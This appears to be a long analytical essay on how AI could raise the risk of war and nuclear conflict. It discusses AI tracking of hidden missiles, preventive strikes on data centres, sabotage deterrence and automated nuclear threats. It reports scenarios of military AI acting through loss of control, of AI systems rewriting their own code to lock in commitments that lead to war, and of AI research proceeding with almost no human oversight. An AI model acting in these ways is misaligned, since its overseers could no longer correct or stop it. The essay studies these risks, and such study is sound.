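AI could also contribute to war without going anywhere near a launch decision. In 2025, four researchers at RAND, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, examined six ways this might happen in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Four of them end in a war that leaders choose:

- AI gives a state a large military or economic advantage, and its leaders see an opportunity for aggression.
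- A state fears that a rival is about to gain such an advantage and attacks to prevent it.
- AI lowers the cost of war in lives and equipment, so aggression looks more affordable.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders pick a fight abroad to deflect anger at home.

The other two are mistakes. A military AI could start or escalate a crisis by taking an action nobody intended, through an accident or a loss of control. Or decision-support tools could give leaders advice that is wrong or very hawkish.

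The RAND researchers conclude that none of this is likely to trigger a major war directly, because the restraints that have held states back in the past still exist. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them. Nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. Institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements limit the damage when something goes wrong.

Deterrence is a good argument against the four deliberate routes. A state with far better AI than its rival would still risk losing its cities if it attacked, unless AI also let it destroy the rival's nuclear weapons first. That would be true even if conventional war became cheaper or the state faced unrest at home. Human oversight is a reasonable safeguard against accidents if people have time to step in and the other side believes it was an accident.

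The restraints are weakest against bad advice, because they work through leaders' own judgement. A leader who badly wants to avoid war, but wrongly believes that missiles are on their way, may think that striking is the least bad option. A small chance of war in each crisis can also add up to a lot of risk. If each of 20 serious crises had an independent 1% chance of becoming a major war, the chance of at least one would be about 18%.

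### How AI could make crises safer

AI could probably reduce the risk most by improving warning of attacks. Horowitz points out that if an algorithm recognised a launch sooner, a leader would have longer to think and would feel less pressure to act on a false warning. By Korobushin's figures, Soviet leaders had a little under 13 minutes to decide once radar had confirmed an attack. If better analysis had shown ten minutes earlier whether the attack was real, they would have had nearly 23 minutes.

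AI might also make fewer mistakes than people do. Horowitz notes that tired, angry or badly trained people make deadly errors in war. According to ScienceBlog, a 2018 RAND study suggested that AI, though still fallible, might eventually make fewer errors than the people it replaced, and that this would be stabilising in the long term. The study also suggested that better analysis of an adversary's actions could reduce the misreadings that lead to unintended escalation. But Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote the study, warned that governments might feel pressure to use AI before it was ready.

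CSIS similarly argues that deterrence breaks down more easily when each side is unsure of the other's strength and intentions, so AI that reduces this uncertainty should help. It also suggests that AI may raise fewer false alarms than people fear. Wars are rare and reconnaissance flights are common, so a model trained on past events would usually classify extra flights as routine. But a model that nearly always predicts peace could be right almost every time and still miss a real attack. Officials worried about missing one could make the system more sensitive, which would cause more false alarms.

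AI could also help before a crisis begins. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay proposes using language models to explore how crises might unfold, while people keep every decision about nuclear weapons. He supplies a language model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then runs a scenario hundreds of times. In one scenario, the United States and China fight a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use in these runs tends to come when a side is about to lose the conventional war in the region, before its national survival is in question. The nuclear use usually stays limited, and most of the simulated wars end in stalemate, a pause or coercive bargaining.

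Keay reports that exercises with human players led him to similar conclusions. This supports his findings less than it seems to, because his simulations already drew on insights from such exercises. Still, he doesn't offer the simulation results as predictions. A government that had studied hundreds of ways for a crisis to go wrong might recognise a dangerous one earlier, and planners could do this work in peacetime, when they have time to argue about it.

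### When a machine shapes the choice

The main reply to Singer is that leaders will indeed insist on deciding, but they may still be choosing among options that a machine selected, based on an assessment that a machine produced. Suppose a president resolves never to retaliate unless there is at least a 95% chance that an attack is real. If a system reports 97% when the evidence supports only 20%, and nobody has time to check, the president could retaliate because of the system's error, despite having set the threshold.

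Singer is probably right that leaders won't follow a machine against their own judgement. The more serious possibility is that its output will form that judgement. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could amplify decision-makers' blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis. Senior commanders have asked for something that could draw on all the results of a wargame when they face a crisis, according to Jacquelyn Schneider, the Stanford wargaming specialist, quoted in Futurism.

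A recent incident shows how an AI's mistake can reach commanders. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story, describes a report that circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what four people familiar with the episode told CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this up in the usual format for intelligence, so it looked like any other report.

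Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since boarding a cargo ship is several steps from war. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and suggests the incident could have led to human extinction, which would have required everything after the boarding to go wrong as well. But he rightly stresses that all this happened under direct human supervision.

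Both sides can find support in the incident. People made every decision and caught the error, as Singer would expect. But they caught it only after the military had begun to act, and they had time to recheck the evidence. If missiles had seemed minutes away, they might not have had that time. Three months before CNN's story, Singer had written that nobody had linked AI's use in the Iran war to the worries that dominate research on AI and nuclear risk. But the incident fits his own warning that AI could lead people to miscalculate.

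Leaders have always depended on other people's assessments, and some have been badly wrong without any AI involved, such as the American government's claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. But AI may make those assessments less independent. A president can now compare advisers who disagree, and can discount one who is always hawkish. If the intelligence agencies, the military staff and the diplomats all use the same model, their reports may agree because they share the same mistake. That agreement could make a leader more confident than one bad report would.

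### What the sceptics still fear

Singer still worries about arms racing, miscalculation and shorter decision times. In earlier arms races, a country could be well behind and still feel reasonably safe. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, yet it remained a serious naval rival. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. With AI, leaders seem to regard second place as defeat, and they fear that a rival who gets ahead could stay ahead permanently. This weakens the argument that militaries will wait for systems that work, because a military that expects to lose the race has a reason to cut testing short.

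The race also makes miscalculation more likely, because nobody can count a rival's AI capabilities the way spies once counted ships. Before the First World War, many people believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. Both technologies in fact favoured the defender, but the belief helped drive Europe into war. Singer sees a similar belief today that AI rewards whoever strikes first. He also expects rival military AI systems to be tested against each other for the first time in a real conflict, since no state will reveal its true capabilities beforehand.

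His third worry is boost-glide missiles, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences and get much closer to their targets before anyone detects them. Singer estimates that they could cut the time leaders have to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Under such pressure, leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in the first days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them. Singer would therefore prioritise limits on these missiles over bans on AI launching nuclear weapons.

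This last worry is hard to reconcile with his confidence that leaders will keep the decision. A president with six minutes to decide can accept or reject a recommendation but has little time to examine it, even if determined to make the decision personally. Faster conventional war adds to the problem. Horowitz doubts that most militaries would give machines full control, but he thinks states that fear losing a war before they can respond could turn to launch on warning and pre-delegation.

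## The case that AI gives states reasons to strike first

Some analysts think AI matters most because it could change the balance of power and give states reasons to attack first. This could happen even if no machine influences a decision to fire. A state that believes a rival can find its nuclear weapons might strike pre-emptively, because it thinks an attack is imminent and its weapons won't survive. A state might also strike preventively, to stop a rival from building AI that would leave it defenceless later.

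### Finding hidden missiles

Nuclear states protect their missiles by burying them in hardened silos or by hiding them. Weapons have long been accurate enough to threaten silos, so the United States, Russia and China also put missiles on submarines or mobile launchers, according to the RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018). In the late 1980s, the United States explored using AI to hunt for hidden missiles. The research project would have turned reconnaissance data into plans for crewed bombers to attack Soviet launchers, but the AI of the time wasn't good enough.

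In 2017, RAND asked nuclear and AI specialists whether newer AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces, and they disagreed. A group of mostly nuclear experts thought it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on AI-generated fakes, thought states could fool such a system because most machine-learning methods are vulnerable to manipulated inputs.

Even after a launcher is found, it can drive away while the weapon is in flight. At 40 km/h, it could be anywhere within about 7 km of its last known position after ten minutes, and anywhere within 20 km after half an hour, an area nine times larger. In RAND's model, covering one launcher takes three 475-kiloton warheads arriving from a submarine in ten minutes, or five 100-kiloton ones. Accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby would need only one or two warheads. From a few minutes away, even conventional weapons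 might work, and a threat to use them is easier to believe. But the attacker would have to move its forces close to the launchers, where the defender might well notice them.

States have kept trying to find mobile missiles. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*, from a US Defense Department information centre, describes growing American spending on AI to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from a foreign policy institute in Philadelphia, found that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing their investment in finding such missiles.

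Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike could succeed. Such a strike would have to prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop any missiles that survived, and overcome leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks the main obstacle has been cost rather than physics, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by automating design and engineering.

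Pimpale would start the search for submarines with radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. The United States plans to launch the first satellite in a radar constellation in 2028. Satellites that scan with lasers could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. Both methods give only temporary sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarines between them.

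In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz doubts that the drones could track submarines, because their size and power are limited and communicating underwater is hard. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a huge number of sensors, so batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI. AI could speed up that engineering, as Pimpale expects, but it can't change how poorly seawater carries radio signals.

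The cost argument also has a gap, because savings on research, development and administration would not be enough to cut costs tenfold. That work takes up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, so if AI did all of it for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from large savings on parts and manufacturing, which Pimpale thinks are possible. For example, a star tracker, which helps a satellite work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand. But the forecast depends on similar savings across most of a satellite or missile.

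### An example with 200 launchers

Suppose a state has 200 mobile launchers, and an attack on all of them at once destroys each with probability p. If the outcomes are independent, then:

P(at least one survives) = 1 − p^200

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 87% |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 18% |

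Even an attacker who could destroy 99% of the launchers would probably face retaliation. But the last fraction of a percentage point matters enormously. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest gain that would make a first strike seem worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy completely, D is the damage from nuclear war if it doesn't, and I is the cost of mounting the strike. Suppose I is negligible, any surviving launcher causes the full damage D, and the enemy has 200 launchers, each with the same independent chance of being destroyed. If that chance is 0.99, the attacker would need to gain about 6.5 times what it stood to lose for the strike to be worthwhile. At 0.999, it would need to gain only about a fifth of what it stood to lose. So deterrence might look solid for years and then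 weaken quickly after a small improvement in tracking.

In a real attack, failures would be correlated, because the attacker would use the same satellites, software and communications to find every launcher. In an extreme case with p at 0.99, the attack has a 99% chance of destroying all 200 launchers and a 1% chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is still two, but the chance that any survive falls from 87% to 1%. Those odds might tempt an attacker willing to take the risk, but if the attack failed, it would face all 200 launchers.

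More realistically, a system might normally give the attacker a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher, but the defender might fool it one time in 20, so that half the launchers survive. The chance that any launchers survive would rise only from 18% to about 22%, but the average number of survivors would rise from 0.2 to about five. The attacker would have trouble estimating how often the defender could fool the system, because the defender would save its best tricks for a war.

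The defender could also build decoys. With three convincing ones for each launcher, the attacker would have 800 targets and, at three warheads each, would need 2,400 warheads instead of 600, out of an American stockpile of about 3,700. War on the Rocks summarises an argument by Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson that AI would struggle to tell launchers from commercial trucks even without decoys, because there are too few images of launchers to train it on. Several AI researchers at the RAND workshops expected better simulations to reduce the need for such images. But simulations could also help the defender design decoys.

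Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND study, has also argued that AI may improve military deception. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarises his view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" and so allow nuclear deterrence to hold. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) suggests that new technologies could expose mobile weapons but also improve deception, warning and communications.

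The example also leaves out submarines. Each can carry many warheads, so for a country that has both submarines and launchers, like Russia or China, one surviving submarine could matter more than several surviving launchers. On the other hand, the attacker's missile defences might stop a few surviving missiles, and launchers that never receive an order may not fire.

### How a vulnerable state might respond

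If nobody knew whether p was 0.9 or 0.999, the two sides would probably plan around different values. A cautious attacker would prepare for 20 surviving launchers, and a cautious defender for none. So AI tracking could put the defender on hair-trigger alert long before it made an attack attractive. This is why Geist and Lohn worry about AI that works "just well enough to feed uncertainty", which they think might be even more dangerous than AI that works reliably.

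The safest response is probably to build more weapons or hide them better. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that China is on course to have 350 new missile silos by the 2030s. It finds a consistent desire for survivability in Chinese writings, even though silos are a poor defence against a disarming strike. Whether a state can keep building depends partly on relative costs. Pimpale imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. If AI made the interceptor ten times cheaper, the two would cost the same. The interceptor would have to become cheaper still before adding a missile cost more than stopping it.

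A state could also fire sooner. Geist and Lohn thought Russia had moved back towards large silo-based missiles partly because it feared for its mobile ones. It would try to launch the silo-based missiles during an attack rather than after it. Or a state could delegate the decision to launch to field commanders or an automatic system, in case an attack killed its leaders.

Horowitz argues that states that doubt their second-strike forces have more reason to automate in dangerous ways. North Korea or Pakistan might be tempted by a faster but less reliable system. He thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon underwater drone, could stem from its weakness in conventional forces, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. If he is right, one state's tracking of another's second-strike forces could lead the other to automate, even if neither intended to attack.

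The claim is plausible, but Horowitz concedes that there is too little evidence to test how AI affects nuclear stability. The Soviet record is mixed. Such doubts may have led to Perimeter, but planners gave up its automatic mode. Fear seems to lead states to consider dangerous automation, but not always to adopt it.

The most dangerous response would be to strike first. Suppose a leader puts the harm from being disarmed at 100 units, and the harm from striking first at 80 because the rival would retaliate. Striking first then makes sense only if the leader is at least 80% sure that an attack is coming. Few crises would justify that much confidence, but a false warning could create it. The threshold would be lower if a first strike could destroy much of the rival's force.

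### What would settle the tracking dispute

Militaries could measure much of what is in dispute. A state could hunt its own launchers and submarines with the best available AI while their crews used decoys and jamming. The important results would be how many weapons the trackers could follow at once, how often they attacked decoys, and how long passed between the last sighting and a simulated hit. Submarine tests would have to cover normal patrol depths and speeds, in good and bad weather.

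If trackers could follow nearly all of a rival's submarines for hours while the crews tried hard to escape, Pimpale's argument would look much stronger. If they regularly lost a tenth of the submarines, the sceptics would be right for now. But governments have little reason to publish such results, because a state that can track its rival's submarines wants to keep the method secret, and a state whose own submarines are vulnerable wants to hide that.

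Wars provide some public evidence about whether strategic forces can survive an attack. CSIS concludes from Israeli and Ukrainian attacks on such forces that survival is becoming harder, but the forces attacked were unhardened, and the attacks reveal little about launchers hidden in forests. The American hunt for Iran's hidden missiles in 2026 is a closer test. An independent count of how many launchers fired before American forces hit them would be useful, though Russia or China could disrupt satellites and drones much more than Iran could.

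### Attacking before a rival's AI arrives

The RAND researchers include preventive war among six ways AI could lead to conflict. Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* examines how it might happen during an AI takeoff, a period when AI automates scientific research and new weapons arrive much faster. At present, a state that starts a nuclear war can expect retaliation. A state far enough ahead in a takeoff might be able to prevent retaliation and take control of the world. Nobody could enforce a promise not to do so, so a rival might go to war while it still could.

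A state could have a reason to attack before its rival's technology is ready. If a government expects its rival to be able to destroy its second-strike force in three years, it has a reason to act before then. The leading state might also attack if new weapons favoured the offence so strongly that it found even a weaker country's research intolerable.

Cotton-Barratt distinguishes these cases from wars that leaders could avoid. In avoidable wars, there may be a peaceful arrangement that everyone prefers, but leaders might miss it because they misunderstand unfamiliar technology or hold out too long for better terms. Cotton-Barratt suggests agreeing early on how to share the power that AI brings, as well as its economic benefits. A lasting slowdown in AI progress would also help, but a temporary pause could make things worse if states kept working in secret or if progress resumed very rapidly.

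*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across nearly all mental work. In a nuclear standoff, waiting is safe because both sides can retaliate. In the paper's model, the winner of the race dominates the loser completely, so the loser has no credible second strike. But the loser would still have its nuclear weapons on the day the winner built AGI. To dominate a nuclear power, the winner would have to find or stop those weapons, which brings back the problems of tracking submarines.

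A preventive attack on a nuclear power would also be extremely risky. Suppose an attack on a rival's data centres would certainly stop its AI programme but had a 50% chance of starting a nuclear war. If the attacker were sure it would otherwise be conquered, the attack would make sense only if conquest were at least half as bad as nuclear war. If the attacker put the chance of conquest at one in four, conquest would have to be at least twice as bad as nuclear war.

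Whether states strike first depends a lot on what their leaders believe. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI concludes from a later version of the study that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Advisers who convince leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power might therefore also convince them to attack.

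Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His options for stopping China from reaching AGI first include preventive strikes on Chinese data centres, according to 华侨网's *鲁莽至极* ("Utterly reckless", 2026), a Chinese-language news story. The story also quotes William Hartung, an arms analyst, who warns that any such strike would risk a war between two nuclear powers. A French report, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes himself calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

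### Sabotage as deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that if a state tried to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, any rival great power would threaten to sabotage the project before it was finished. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

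In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage is realistic because advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide underground, security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. They particularly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with almost no human oversight. Rivals would start with milder sabotage and escalate if the project continued. Unlike nuclear retaliation, the sabotage would come before the harm it was meant to prevent.

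A RAND critique by Iskander Rehman and colleagues, which Hendrycks and Khoja answer, points to a weakness in the threat. A state that gives in loses its AI project, and a state that suffers sabotage loses the same thing. Suppose sabotage works with probability s, superintelligence is worth V, and a saboteur also imposes an extra penalty C. The state will carry on if:

(1 − s)V > sC

Without an extra penalty, continuing the project looks better than stopping, even if sabotage works 99 times in 100. If sabotage works nine times in ten, the penalty has to be at least a ninth of V for stopping to look at least as good. Bombing data centres would raise the penalty, but it would also make war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can help without stopping a project, because the developer has to spend money on protection and may choose less dangerous methods.

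However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that making AI projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage could backfire, because only the threat of missile strikes would remain and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

Rivals also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that they can't observe each other's progress reliably enough. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *Refining MAIM*, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would be too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months or years according to most projections, and that inspections could help rivals agree on earlier warning signs.

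Their broader reply is that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. MAIM didn't create these problems, but an open policy of sabotage could add another, because a government that expected sabotage might mistake an ordinary data-centre failure for an attack.

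Other proposals aim to make losing the race less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry to argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that a leading state might avert preventive war just by making its adversaries more confident that it won't use its power against them. That could be hard, since they would have to trust its intentions when they could no longer resist it.

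### How much depends on delegation

States could have these reasons to strike first even if people made every decision about war. If people checked every image of a launcher and approved every strike, the other side would still fear losing its missiles. Preventive war needs even less delegation, since a president could order an attack on a data centre without using AI. Intelligence recursion does involve delegating decisions to AI, but those decisions concern research rather than war.

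Delegation matters more in how a frightened state responds. If a rival's tracking leads it to adopt launch on warning with automated sensors, or to let a system fire if its leaders die, that creates a risk of accidental war. The attacker might delegate too. With 200 moving targets and only minutes to hit them, nobody could check each identification properly, so the software would in practice choose what to strike.

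Keeping people in charge of launches would therefore leave much of this danger in place. Limits on the tracking and striking forces would address it more directly. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a certain distance from mobile launchers. Pimpale mentions caps on satellites and interceptors, but doubts that a leading state would accept a treaty that benefited only its rival.

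## The case that AI negotiators could commit states to wars neither wants

A treaty that capped satellites and interceptors would leave both sides far better off than a nuclear war, as would many less ambitious deals. Governments sometimes fight anyway. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked how this could happen between leaders who understand the harm war does. AI negotiators could cause such wars in a new way if two governments gave their systems fixed demands or threats and discovered that these were incompatible only when it was too late to change them.

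### War as a failed bargain

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division of the spoils the war would produce. Fearon therefore argues that an explanation of war has to show what stopped the two sides from finding a settlement they both preferred, and not only that a leader expected to gain from fighting.

Suppose states A and B are disputing a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and the two sides' costs are c_A and c_B, the bargaining range is:

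p − c_A < A's share < p + c_B

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their losses from fighting added together. In a nuclear war, each side could lose many times what the territory is worth, so almost any division of it would be better for both than fighting.

Fearon gives three reasons why states might still fail to agree on a deal within the range. One is private information: each government knows more about its own forces and resolve than the other does, and has a reason to exaggerate both. If A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8 and B thinks A's chance is only 0.55, A will hold out for 0.7 and B will offer at most 0.65. Talking may not bring their estimates closer. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians looked down on the Japanese army. Japan was willing to compromise, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of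 their forces. Explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

A deal can also fail because nobody can make the two sides keep it. If A is growing stronger, it can't credibly promise to keep offering B today's terms. B may then attack to avoid having to accept worse terms later, even if it doesn't expect A ever to invade. A large advantage for whoever attacks first can cause a similar problem. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.5 if B does. If A needs a share of at least 0.65 to refrain from attacking, and B will refrain only if A's share is below 0.6, no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often eliminated every deal both sides would prefer to war, even in July 1914, but he thinks they narrow the range of such deals and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

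Finally, some prizes, such as a throne, may be impossible to divide. Fearon finds this reason for war the least convincing, because states can pay each other, trade concessions on other issues or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. When states don't do these things, he thinks domestic politics is more likely to be the obstacle than the prize itself.

### Winning by giving up the freedom to concede

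The bargaining range shows which deals are possible, but not which one the states will reach. A would like 0.69, and B would like to concede only 0.51. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the advantage often goes to whoever can give up the freedom to concede. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. The seller can see that the buyer would now rather not buy the house than pay $17,000, so the seller's best choice is to accept $16,000.

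A government can do something similar by negotiating through an agent whose instructions it can't change in time. An AI system could be an unusually rigid agent. A diplomat with strict orders might still phone the capital or notice that the situation has changed, but a program with a fixed minimum will stick to it unless its designers allowed for exceptions.

Schelling also saw a weakness in such commitments. The seller could find the person who took the bet and pay them a small sum to cancel it. Similarly, a rival could wait for a government to reprogram its negotiator. The commitment is fully believable only if the government cannot override the negotiator, but the government would need an override if its instructions turned out to be a mistake.

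Things can also go wrong if both sides use the tactic. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, with each offer binding as soon as its author signs it. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, which leaves them "bound to incompatible positions". Suppose A's government programs its system to accept no less than 0.68, and B's programs its system to concede no more than 0.52. Either position alone would lead to a deal, since it is slightly better than war for the other side, but together they rule out every deal. If the two sides then fight, they destroy 0.2 of value, even though they agreed about the military balance and neither wanted a war.

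Two sensible governments could both take this risk. Suppose that they would settle on 0.6 if neither had bound itself:

| | B stays flexible | B concedes at most 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | A gets 0.60, B gets 0.40 | A gets 0.52, B gets 0.48 |
| A accepts at least 0.68 | A gets 0.68, B gets 0.32 | War: A gets 0.50, B gets 0.30 |

A gains 0.08 by binding itself if B has stayed flexible, and loses 0.02 if B hasn't. So A does better on average by binding itself unless it is more than 80% sure that B has already done so, and the same is true for B.

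If each side would lose ten times the value of the territory in a war, A should bind itself only if the chance that B had done so was below 0.8%. This is a good reason to expect governments to be much more careful with commitments that could lead to nuclear war. But larger losses from war also widen the bargaining range, so a government that bound itself when its rival had not could demand a much bigger share.

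The example also assumes that deadlock leads to war. Schelling's letter writers fail to make a sale, and governments whose diplomats reach deadlock usually go on disagreeing. War follows only if one side attacks, perhaps because it has already committed itself to attacking if it doesn't get its way. A machine that controls a threat is therefore much more dangerous than one that controls only a negotiating position.

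### Automated nuclear threats

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) apply the same logic to nuclear threats. They argue that an automatic launch system could make such threats easier to believe because no leader would have to decide again whether to carry them out. People would still have to build the system, turn it on and leave it running. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that leaders may be reluctant to do this, because they would risk escalation and lose personal control.

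*Delegating Destruction* (2026), the published version of the study, gives the full results of the British surveys about a Russian invasion of Estonia. In each of the three experiments, Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version of the scenario, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm the threat in both.

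In September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. The automated version said outright that a computer would make the final decision. Those who read it put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the others, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 11% of the others. In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people, but removed the sentence about the computer's final decision because a real system might have an override. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

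In October 2024, 117 members of parliament each read both versions, in random order. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. If automation had no effect, a difference that large would appear only about 2% of the time. Schwartz and Horowitz compared each MP's two answers, which provides stronger evidence than the same gap between two small groups of MPs would. But reading both versions also made the difference between them obvious, which may have encouraged some MPs to give different answers.

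The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, so greater credibility doesn't seem to explain why they backed down from the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine, since nobody can reason with a computer. Or the MPs may have thought that backing down from an unprecedented automated threat would be easier to justify to voters.

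These results suggest that automation could give a government some leverage, but far too little to offset the danger. In the first experiment, between 42% and 47% of the public still supported crossing the red line. Suppose a leader would carry out a defied nuclear threat one time in ten, and an automatic system would do so every time. Automation would then make nuclear use less likely only if it cut the chance of defiance by more than 90%, and the effects in the surveys are much smaller than that.

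Leaders might not believe that automation makes accidents more likely. The public thought an automated system made an accidental Russian launch more likely, by over 13 points in the first experiment, but the MPs' answers showed no significant increase. If other politicians think as the MPs do, fear of accidents may do less to deter them from building such systems.

### Racing to commit first

If committing first gives an advantage, both sides have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that advanced AI systems could be especially prone to such races. A system that chooses actions only by their consequences will usually give in to a threat it believes. Others therefore gain by threatening it, and it gains by committing in advance never to give in. The sooner it commits, the more it can influence the others, but the less it knows about them.

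War can follow even if neither side is greedy. Suppose A's system considers 0.6 a fair share for A because it matches A's chance of winning, while B's system considers an equal split fair. If both have committed to fight anyone who demands more than a fair share, they will go to war. In Kokotajlo's own example, two AI systems adopt slightly different rules for what counts as bullying, meet years later and end up in all-out war. He argues that people can rarely make lifelong commitments at will, but that an AI system could do so by changing its code.

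Kokotajlo offered the argument tentatively, and it concerns future systems that can rewrite themselves, not software that a foreign ministry might buy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that a sensible system could make greedy demands pointless. If someone demands $6 out of $10 when a fair share would be $5, the system should accept slightly less often than five times in six, so that the greedy side averages less than the $5 it would get by asking for a fair share.

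This works less well when refusal means war. In the territorial dispute, war is still worth 0.5 to A, so B's system would have to refuse a demand for 0.68 at least 44% of the time to leave A no better off for making it. If war cost each side ten times the value of the territory, refusing 0.8% of the time would be enough. That is much safer than always refusing, but B would have to be willing to fight a ruinous war over about one in every 125 such demands.

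Kokotajlo answered that properly rational systems would probably handle these cases well, but he wasn't confident that people would build such systems. The problem remains unsettled. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) can solve it, but its writer later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broader survey by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, builds on earlier work that includes Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems. It describes the ability to make credible commitments as dual-use, because it makes promises believable but also makes extortion and brinkmanship more effective. If a commitment is credible only when no person can intervene, a government that wants credibility has a reason to delegate the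 decision to AI. One commitment can also trigger others. If several allies had automated their promises to defend each other, one mistaken trigger could bring them all into a war.

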